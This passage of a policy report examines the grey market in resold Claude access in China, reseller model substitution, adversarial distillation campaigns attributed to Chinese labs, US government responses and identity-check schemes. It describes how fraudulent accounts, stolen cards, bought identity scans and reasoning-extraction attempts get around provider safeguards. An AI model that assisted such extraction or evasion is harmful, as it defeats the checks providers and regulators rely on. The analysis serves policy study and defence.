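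Resellers also exploit discounts meant for companies and universities and buy unused allowances from other account holders. Some pay for accounts with stolen cards, so the accounts cost them almost nothing. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraud.

#### Substituted models

Part of the discount may come from giving customers a cheaper model than the one they ordered. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, tested for this. They had identified 17 services, which appeared in the code for 187 research papers, and they audited three of them in depth. They tested eight models at each by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models.

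In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services advertised GPT-5 but gave answers resembling those of GLM-4, a Chinese open-weight model. Another sold what appeared to be a small version of Alibaba's Qwen as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A customer with easy questions might never notice that switch. The two models scored almost the same on a test of scientific knowledge (43% and 45%), but Qwen solved only 3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 14% for GPT-4o-mini.

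When the researchers tested the method on services they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was answering, it gave the right verdict 96% of the time. A mismatch doesn't always mean the customer was cheated. In four of the 11 cases, the model that seemed to be answering was larger or newer than the one advertised.

In the audit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical questions through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Qian, who describes the audit as covering all 17 services, cites this gap as evidence of model swapping, but all three resellers' answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on the identity test. Something was badly wrong with what they sold, but the researchers could not determine the cause from the scores. They did not test Claude, so the 11-in-24 rate can't be applied to the Claude market.

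Substitution may leave a criminal with a weaker model, but it also keeps the request from reaching the frontier developer, which might have caught it through its filters and logs.

#### The sale of logs

A station can store every prompt and answer that passes through it. Records of a programming session can include the customer's code, the steps the model took and the solution that worked, which are all useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian or wrote publicly that stations offer cheap access to attract customers and make their profit by selling these logs. She could not verify that operators sell them systematically, or to whom. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face, but they may not have come from stations. Some developers also warn that a station could use the records for fraud or blackmail.

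### When resale stops paying

A short calculation helps explain why bans alone may not end the trade. Suppose that an account brings the reseller *v* dollars a day, that the provider bans it on any given day with probability *h*, and that a replacement costs *c* dollars. Under a constant daily risk *h*, an account lasts 1/*h* days on average, so the expected gain from each one is

*v*/*h* − *c*.

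In an invented example, an account earns $10 a day (*v*), faces a ban rate of 0.1 per day (*h*) and costs $5 to replace (*c*). It lasts ten days on average and earns $100, or $95 after the replacement cost. The provider could reduce that profit by doubling the ban rate, raising the replacement cost to $40 or halving the account's daily earnings.

| What the provider changes | *v* | *h* | *c* | Expected gain per account |
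|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 | 0.1 | $5 | $95 |
| Ban rate | $10 | 0.2 | $5 | $45 |
| Replacement cost | $10 | 0.1 | $40 | $60 |
| Daily earnings | $5 | 0.1 | $5 | $45 |
| Ban rate and replacement cost | $10 | 0.2 | $40 | $10 |
| Ban rate and daily earnings | $5 | 0.2 | $5 | $20 |
| Replacement cost and daily earnings | $5 | 0.1 | $40 | $10 |
| All three | $5 | 0.2 | $40 | −$15 |

Resale loses money only when all three changes are combined. Better detection raises *h*, stricter sign-up and payment checks raise *c*, and lower usage limits or smaller free credits reduce *v*. At the starting values, faster bans alone could not make resale unprofitable, because the reseller would earn $10 and spend $5 on each account even if the provider closed it at the end of its first day. Faster bans can make resale unprofitable when accounts are more expensive to replace. At a replacement cost of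 $40, an account that earns $10 a day has to last four days to break even, and one that earns $5 a day has to last eight.

The example treats the resale price as fixed, but stations could charge more if accounts became scarce. In the case with all three changes, the reseller would break even if daily earnings per account rose from $5 to $8. If the $5 reflected a price of 10% of the official rate, customers would then pay 16%, still an 84% discount. Selling logs for $3 a day per account would also let the reseller break even, without a price rise. The ban rate would also depend on the reseller's behaviour, since an account in constant use is probably easier to detect. A careful operator might accept lower daily earnings to keep each account for longer.

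Some buyers, such as intelligence services or state-backed laboratories that want training data, do not need to make a profit and can pay more than the market price for access. Controls that drive commercial resellers out of business would still affect these buyers, who would have to obtain their own accounts and could no longer hide their traffic among that of other customers.

### Whether each new check feeds the trade

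Qian doubts that more checks will help. Anthropic first blocked China by location, then asked for phone numbers and foreign payment cards, and in April 2026 began asking some users for an identity document and a live photograph. She says each measure led to businesses that sell ways around it, just as the Great Firewall created a large trade in tools for evading censorship. She argues that the businesses that serve ordinary programmers could also serve a terrorist.

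The trade also harms people who have never used Claude. Someone who sells a face scan for an AI company's identity check may later find that a stranger has used it to open a bank account. Many of the people who sell their scans are poor, and stricter checks raise demand for their identities. As an indication of the price, Qian cites the black market around Worldcoin, a project that registered people by scanning their eyes, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

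However, a check that people can get past for $30 still adds $30 to the cost of each account. In the example above, adding this to the starting replacement cost lowers the gain per account from $95 to $65, which the reseller could easily bear. But it would make reselling a $100 free credit unprofitable, since that brings in $15 at most. It would also deter some buyers if stations passed the cost on. Qian herself describes Chinese laboratories, universities and independent developers as short of money, and people who came for a discount are likely to leave when it shrinks.

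Prices are a rough test, and so far they support Qian's view. In 2025 she found stations selling a dollar's worth of usage for one yuan, and in May 2026 she reported the same price. In between, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate and began identity checks, though by May the checks were only weeks old and applied only to some users. Lenhard's list from June 2026 shows even deeper discounts at the cheapest stations. DT Next reports that as controls tightened, some resellers switched to business contracts with Anthropic or AWS.

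Customers pay extra for more dependable access. In 2025 an official Claude Pro account with a private connection cost 199 yuan (about $27) a month on Taobao, when Anthropic charged $20. A version that ran through a reseller's own website cost 65 yuan (about $9). API customers may also get less for the same price, because a reseller whose costs rise can keep its advertised price and quietly send more requests to a cheaper model.

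## The campaigns to copy US models and the government response

Some buyers of resold access are AI companies engaged in adversarial distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Distillation itself is a standard technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. CNAS describes four ways a rival can use another company's outputs. The rival can train its model on the answers or on the step-by-step reasoning behind them. It can also use the stronger model to remove errors from the rival's training data, or to grade the rival model's attempts at hard problems so that the rival model learns which approaches work.

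Copying matters for misuse because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. A model that learns programming from Claude's answers also gets better at writing code for cyberattacks, but it may not refuse to write it unless its developer trains it to. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), argues that the danger multiplies when a developer publishes the copy's weights. Anthropic later gave the example of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says Zhipu took hacking skills from US models to develop it, and a US testing centre rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattack so far. The rating does not show how much of that skill came from copying, or how GLM-5.3's safeguards compare with Claude's.

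### The companies Anthropic accused

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed requests meant for copying Claude with other customers' requests. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mainly about programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis and images. In DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges, Claude sometimes graded answers and sometimes rewrote politically sensitive questions into a form that Chinese censors would accept.

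Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign in progress and found that its timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their systems. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic holds the logs and its post does not name the other companies.

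Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to two members of the Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. It focused on software engineering and multi-step tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic blamed operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, a less specific claim than tracing accounts to named researchers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes the letter in some detail but mentions no evidence linking the operators to Alibaba.

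Over those 45 days, each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. If Anthropic was closing some accounts and the operators were replacing them, the accounts in use at any one time must have averaged more. Still, the figure helps explain why a provider has to compare accounts to find a campaign like this.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Anthropic's February post includes no reply from the three companies it named. The Chinese embassy dismissed a similar accusation from the White House in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Critics can also point out that US AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China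 of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes. This makes it harder for the companies to argue that training on someone else's output is theft in itself, though it does not excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names.

### How much Chinese progress copying explains

Anthropic says that recent advances at the Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. It adds that people who don't know this wrongly treat the advances as proof that US export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic supports those controls, so the claim also helps its policy case. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concludes more cautiously that the public record does not yet establish how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

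The amount of text gives a rough idea. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS sets this against the training of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. CNAS says that even a third of the Claude material would exceed this "by orders of magnitude". A third would in fact be about 8 to 21 times as much, and the three companies did not take equal shares. Applying Lambert's rate to each company gives very different amounts:

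| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion | 42–113 times |

DeepSeek's detected share was therefore smaller than the dataset in CNAS's comparison, while MiniMax and Alibaba took far more. These are only the exchanges that Anthropic found. DeepSeek may have taken others that Anthropic missed, or used other US companies' models.

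The amount of text copied doesn't show how much it helped. Epoch AI tested some publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved their scores on specific benchmarks. Measuring the effect on a leading Chinese model would require training it twice, with and without the copied data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to US ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Copying would produce that pattern, but so would focusing limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

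CNAS argues that these companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if copying were not worthwhile. It probably is worthwhile, but according to Uren, resold access can cost 70–90% less than the official price, so even a modest improvement could justify the expense. CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who seemed to confirm that the practice is widespread. This is good evidence that Chinese laboratories copy US models and find it useful, but much weaker evidence that they would fall far behind without it.

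Better defences may eventually show how much Chinese progress depends on copying US models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in April that distilled models might not keep their abilities as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese progress should slow once US companies make copying difficult. The cause of any slowdown would still be hard to isolate, because the Commerce Department also tightened its rules on rented chips in November 2026.

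### Responses from companies and the US government

Most of the official response so far consists of statements, threats and a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Signal sharing among AI companies | Under way by April | In use, with legal limits |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | 23 April | Adopted, but sets no penalties |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Introduced 15 April | Proposed; through a House committee only |
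| Treasury warning about sanctions | 22 July | Threat only |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | 8 September | Adopted as voluntary advice |
| Anthropic's technical changes | Announced 12 October | Applied |

#### Signal sharing

A campaign spread over several providers may look small to each of them. In February Anthropic said it was giving technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud hosts and the authorities. By April it was also exchanging information with OpenAI and Google to detect copying, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Some of this sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum.

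CNAS wants the companies to build a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from a prompt or another suspicious signal. Two companies with similar or matching hashes would know they probably faced the same campaign, without showing each other what their customers had written. Technology companies already share hashes of terrorist material. In June, however, the Forum did not include xAI, the maker of Grok. CNAS also wanted routing services such as OpenRouter to take part.

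Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, which makes companies cautious about sharing information. A Just Security analysis argues that narrow sharing for security would probably survive a court's scrutiny, but each exchange needs its own legal analysis, and company lawyers tend to limit sharing when they are unsure it is legal. US regulators addressed the same worry about cybersecurity in 2014 by stating that properly designed sharing should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added a legal exemption in 2015. Neither clearly covers distillation, because it abuses a commercial service and involves no malware or break-in. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security analyst works, asked regulators for a similar statement on AI in April, and CNAS did the same in June.

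Permission from antitrust regulators would not be enough on its own, because a privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, also restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property", but CNAS considers it unsettled whether this covers routine sharing across an industry. Official guidance could clarify the exception but not widen it.

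These limits also matter to customers. A customer banned by mistake currently loses access to only one company's models. If companies acted on each other's warnings without checking them, the same mistake could cut the customer off from several companies' models.

#### The White House memorandum

On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), signed by Kratsios. The memo said the government had information that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. It said the government would share what it knew with AI companies, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. The government would also "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memo did not commit it to any penalty. Security Management, a trade magazine, asked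 the White House for more detail and got no reply.

The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. But the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began on 22 April, the day before the memorandum, and continued for six weeks after it. If Anthropic is right, neither its public accusations in February nor the memorandum deterred the operators.

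#### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced this bill, H.R. 8283, on 15 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*).

The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which companies from countries of concern had copied US models, and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The State Department would keep a public list of them. Commerce Department officials and an interagency committee would have to vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, the department's list of foreign parties that cannot be sent controlled items without a licence. The vote would also cover certain majority-owned affiliates, to prevent companies from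 using subsidiaries to avoid the restrictions. The president could choose to freeze the companies' US assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

Just Security defends the president's discretion because a government that can postpone sanctions can offer to do so in return for better behaviour. The public list and annual reports to Congress would also produce evidence that doesn't come only from the companies that say they are victims.

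*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan, describes objections to how the government would compile that list. Critics say the bill relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can rewrite at any time. They also say the bill requires too little evidence before naming a company, so the government might just repeat what AI companies tell it. The proposed remedy is to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic copying, and to publish a summary of the evidence in each case. That seems sensible, because it would still cover the campaigns Anthropic describes but exclude a researcher who broke a contract term without lying about who they were.

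In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283. Just Security had expected lawmakers might attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which was still unfinished on 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names four bills whose chip restrictions lawmakers were trying to add to the defence bill, and H.R. 8283 is not one of them. If H.R. 8283 does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have Democratic majorities. The unanimous committee vote suggests that it could still find support there.

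A separate bipartisan proposal from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

#### The Treasury's warning and the security agencies' advisory

The debate intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had packed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, and on 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for Chinese firms that conduct covert, industrial-scale distillation, as Güldoğan (2026) reported in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property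 theft*. Hansen was still calling for Entity List designations in November. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies to the list, all from Southeast Asia. They included Megaspeed, a data centre company that had faced allegations over chips.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory. They named the four companies that Anthropic had accused by June, plus StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop reported that the agencies accused Moonshot of copying 18 US models, including Fable 5, and DeepSeek of using models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and said Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged it without directing it.

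The advisory strengthens the case against the accused companies, since the agencies have intelligence that Anthropic lacks. But the government had already promised to exchange information with US AI companies and may have relied partly on their records, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation. It imposes no penalties. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, it recommends that US developers improve detection, change how their models respond to suspected copying and share intelligence.

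#### Anthropic's technical changes

Anthropic's response had the clearest reported effect. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90–99%. The changes mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which Anthropic considers the most valuable material for a copier. The company restricted how this reasoning can move between accounts and added a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract it. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to copying, some within two hours of a campaign starting.

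Anthropic changed its prices as well. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reported. If every request costs *p* and the filter blocks a share *b* of them, each successful one costs

*p*/(1 − *b*).

If 90% of requests were blocked, a copier would pay for ten requests on average to get one useful answer. The actual cost increase is probably less than tenfold, because a blocked request may cost less than an answered one, and someone using a stolen card pays for neither. Even so, blocking requests is a small piece of regulatory redesign because it makes failed attempts expensive for all paying copiers, including those Anthropic has not identified.

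The 90–99% figure refers to reasoning tokens, but three of the four uses that CNAS describes need only Claude's ordinary answers. MiniMax's very large campaign, for example, mostly targeted programming and tool use, where a finished solution is valuable even without the reasoning behind it. Total copying may therefore have fallen by much less. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, and Clubic notes that the results come from internal evaluations and that the company does not know how long the protection will last.

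Lawful customers bear some of the burden. Anthropic puts the filter's false positive rate below 0.1%, which could mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones, and customers may have to pay for them. Several developers had to change their software to keep it working. Anthropic says it has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, so here it put staying ahead of competitors above making the sale.

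### Whether a combined package would work

CNAS argues that no single group can stop the copying of US models. Developers can observe the requests but face legal limits on sharing what they find. Resellers profit from hiding their customers. The government can punish companies but does not have the logs. CNAS therefore recommends combining better detection with penalties. AI companies would share detection signals, and the NSA would help them identify who was behind the accounts. The Commerce Department would put resellers on the Entity List and tell US companies to look closely at any new reseller that resembled a listed one, since these businesses often close and reopen under other names.

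The Entity List has a gap, however, because the Commerce Department does not currently treat cloud computing or API answers as controlled items. US companies would have to screen a listed reseller but might still be free to answer its requests. CNAS proposes a presidential order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency. The order would bar US companies from providing AI services to designated firms. It would also freeze the US assets of resellers in the first round, and those of the Chinese developers if they kept copying. CNAS also wants Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. CNAS is inconsistent about what the order could do alone. It says in one place that the order would overcome the limits of the Entity List, and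 in another that the order could not fully stop US providers from serving designated firms without the Remote Access Security Act.

Closing this gap would change little at Anthropic, which already refuses to serve Chinese companies. The copiers used fraudulent accounts, and a law against serving Moonshot would not make its accounts easier to identify. The law could matter more at cloud hosts and routing services, which have less commercial reason to look for copying and would then face legal penalties for carelessness.

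Uren doubts that any of this would change much. The resale market has many other customers, so it does not depend on the laboratories that copy models. Those laboratories can also train on resellers' logs without running their own campaigns. Uren expects the market to adjust to any government restriction short of an outright ban. He thinks the temporary export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June probably prevented Chinese copying, but only because they stopped almost everyone from using the models.

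The evidence on access supports Uren, since resellers have survived years of bans and location checks. But copiers also need useful outputs, and if Anthropic's October figures are even roughly right, the company sharply reduced what people could take from Claude without closing the market or banning the public. A reseller may still have thousands of working accounts, but the records it sells are worth less if they contain no reasoning. Uren was writing about government restrictions, so this does not refute his prediction, but it weakens his broader conclusion that the United States cannot beat the trade in copied outputs, at least while the new protections last.

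Uren considers penalties on particular companies more promising than action against the market. Alibaba is listed in New York and operates in the United States, so it has a lot to lose from sanctions. A laboratory with few US assets has less to lose, and sanctions could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. Just Security warns that sanctions would also hurt US companies by creating screening costs for cloud providers and hard legal questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

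The larger difficulty is that the US government may not carry out its threats. The president already has emergency powers and the Commerce Department already controls the Entity List, so neither has to wait for H.R. 8283. In April, an analyst interviewed for O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* predicted that President Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing in May. Uren reports that in mid-June the administration was ready to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List but held back to avoid raising tensions. By 11 May, in the middle of the campaign that Anthropic describes, Commerce had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba, though none had shipped that month. The discretion that Just Security values gives the government leverage only if Chinese companies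 believe the government might act.

CNAS's case for penalties therefore remains untested. The government could test it by sanctioning one accused company that does substantial business in the United States and giving it clear conditions for relief. AI companies could then compare how much copying they trace to that company and to the other five in the September advisory. If the amount fell only for the sanctioned company, that would suggest the penalty had worked, unless the company had started buying the same material from someone else.

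## Identity checks on customers

A sanction on Alibaba or Moonshot has little effect if AI providers can't tell when they are serving either company. Banks have a similar problem with criminals who hide behind shell companies. To address it, governments impose know-your-customer (KYC) rules on banks, which require a business to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before or while serving it.

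*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what US law requires of banks. A bank must identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It must also rate how risky customers are and investigate the riskier ones more closely. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to the government. AI providers have adopted only some of these measures.

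| Part of KYC | Banks | AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Verify every customer | Anthropic asks some users for photo ID |
| Beneficial ownership | Identify the people behind a company | Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control; OpenAI and Google serve some of them |
| Risk rating | Look harder at risky customers | Anthropic asks for ID when users reach certain capabilities |
| Monitoring | Watch transactions | Filter prompts, store logs and compare accounts |
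| Reporting | Must report suspicious activity | Mostly report by choice |

Unlike the banks, the AI companies began by closing accounts and added identity checks later. Anthropic was already closing more than a million accounts every six months in late 2024, but it began asking for photo ID only in April 2026. It still knew little about its customers that June, when the US government told it to keep two models from foreigners. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, and switched the models off for everyone.

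### Anthropic's ownership rule and photo-ID checks

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in unsupported countries, the first time a provider had cut off customers because of who owned them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Anthropic warned that Beijing could force such companies to share data, and that they might use Claude to build tools for the Chinese military or to train a rival model.

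Anthropic's ownership threshold of 50% is looser than the one banks follow. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, counts anyone with at least 25% of a company as a beneficial owner. However, a bank only has to identify that owner, whereas Anthropic refuses the customer.

Indirect ownership can give a company control of a customer without a majority share. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of the customer. Multiplying the two shares gives the Chinese company only 36% of the customer, but it controls the holding company and through it the customer. Anthropic's 2025 text seems to cover this case, because it bars companies that are "subject to control" from unsupported countries and gives majority ownership as one example. The terms that took effect in November 2026 list control separately. Anthropic must still decide whether a Chinese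 investor with 40% of a company controls it.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that large Chinese firms were still using Claude. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, the payments company Ant gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. This broke Anthropic's terms but apparently no US or Chinese law, so Anthropic's main remedy was to close the accounts.

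A better check at sign-up could have caught Ant, since a company's parent is often on public record. It would have been much less effective against ByteDance, because an engineer there can pass an identity check with their own passport and face, neither of which shows who is paying for the subscription.

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual verifying their identity now needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, student cards, temporary paper documents or digital licences. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The list does not include the organisation's owners, so Anthropic presumably has to find them in company registers or infer them from other signs.

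A contractor called Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them, for example when a user appeals. Anthropic says it does not train its models on them. Users may be asked to verify their identity when they try certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the company formalised the arrangement in a privacy policy on 8 July, covering its free and paid consumer plans. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will face a check. Outsiders cannot judge whether the checks keep misusers out without knowing that share and how often users who pass are later banned.

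### OpenAI, Google and the Singapore subsidiaries

OpenAI and Google don't apply an ownership rule like Anthropic's. Both confirmed to the Financial Times in July 2026 that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explains that the sales were still legal because US controls applied to named companies and places, not to Chinese-owned firms in general.

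OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies outside mainland China, in places where it believes it can enforce its safeguards. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper. Google offers its tools in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. It conceded that geographical limits do little to stop a determined user.

OpenAI's approach has some merit, because a subsidiary that signs a contract in its own name is easier to watch than the same company hidden behind employees' accounts, and it has legitimate access to lose. In June OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba after it suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* adds that OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it. But if Anthropic's accusation against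 Alibaba is right, a company that contracts openly with one provider may still be secretly copying another's models.

Anthropic's policy is based on the premise that the Chinese government can pressure companies registered elsewhere, and the case of Manus supports this. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale. According to Fortune, Manus's continuing presence in China was enough for the government to claim jurisdiction. A subsidiary with no staff or technology in China might be harder to pressure, but the subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent have parent companies there.

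### Proposals for a legal duty

In 2023, no US law required cloud companies to verify who was renting their AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed that year a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for customers whose total computation passed a threshold, initially about the amount needed to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total without looking at the customer's data. For customers above the threshold, the companies would verify the identities of the customer, its directors and its owners, ask what the computing was for, and report anyone who matched the government's description of a high-risk customer.

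Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would have applied to only a handful of customers. That keeps the burden small but leaves out most of the misuse described so far. Scammers who write messages with ChatGPT and resellers of Claude accounts don't rent chips. Egan and Heim deliberately did not cover the use of finished models. They also expected some customers to split up large projects to stay under the threshold, as people had split cash transactions once banks had to report those above $10,000.

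The Commerce Department (2024) proposed a broader duty in January 2024, based partly on a presidential order from 2021. US cloud providers would have to verify all their foreign customers, whatever they used the service for, and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report any deal with a foreigner that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

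*Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that a provider can identify its foreign customers only by asking Americans for proof as well. It also argued that the reports would contain subscriber details that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to hand over without legal process. The same law limits how far AI companies can share signs of copying.

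Allison and Triolo expected the Department of Commerce to finalize its proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers before the end of 2024 (*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, 2024), but it did not. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since.

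The Commerce Department's new rule on rented chips created a narrower duty in November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips must now ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have headquarters or owners in China or certain other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't say, the supplier is presumed to have known of a prohibited use. This gives the supplier a strong reason to insist on an answer. The 2024 proposal was meant to achieve the same result by prescribing documents. The new rule also covers a data centre's tenants if they train or provide models for companies with such headquarters or owners. An AI company that rents a lot of computing abroad could therefore face questions about its own customers, although the rule does not require it to check the passports of people who send prompts.

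#### Institutions that vouch for biologists

Some AI tools design proteins or genomes, and nobody can reliably predict from a new design whether it would be dangerous. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore proposes checking the user first. A researcher would apply through a university, hospital or company, which would confirm the person's identity and role and vouch for the project. The tool's host would decide which institutions to trust and set stricter requirements for more dangerous tools.

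The host would then screen designs for resemblance to known pathogens and watch for behaviour that didn't fit the declared project. A vaccine researcher who generated something like an influenza protein could carry on after a review, but the same output from someone who had claimed to study mitochondria would prompt a closer investigation. Hosts would share lists of people they had excluded, and an institution that kept vouching for bad users could lose access for all its staff.

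Vouching leaves the judgement to people who know the applicant and gives them something to lose. Feldman and colleagues compare it to US rules on dangerous pathogens, under which laboratories control daily access while the federal government checks individuals against security criteria. Their scheme could start without a government check, which makes it quicker to introduce but weaker against front institutions, which they concede a well-resourced state could set up. Independent researchers would need a sponsor.

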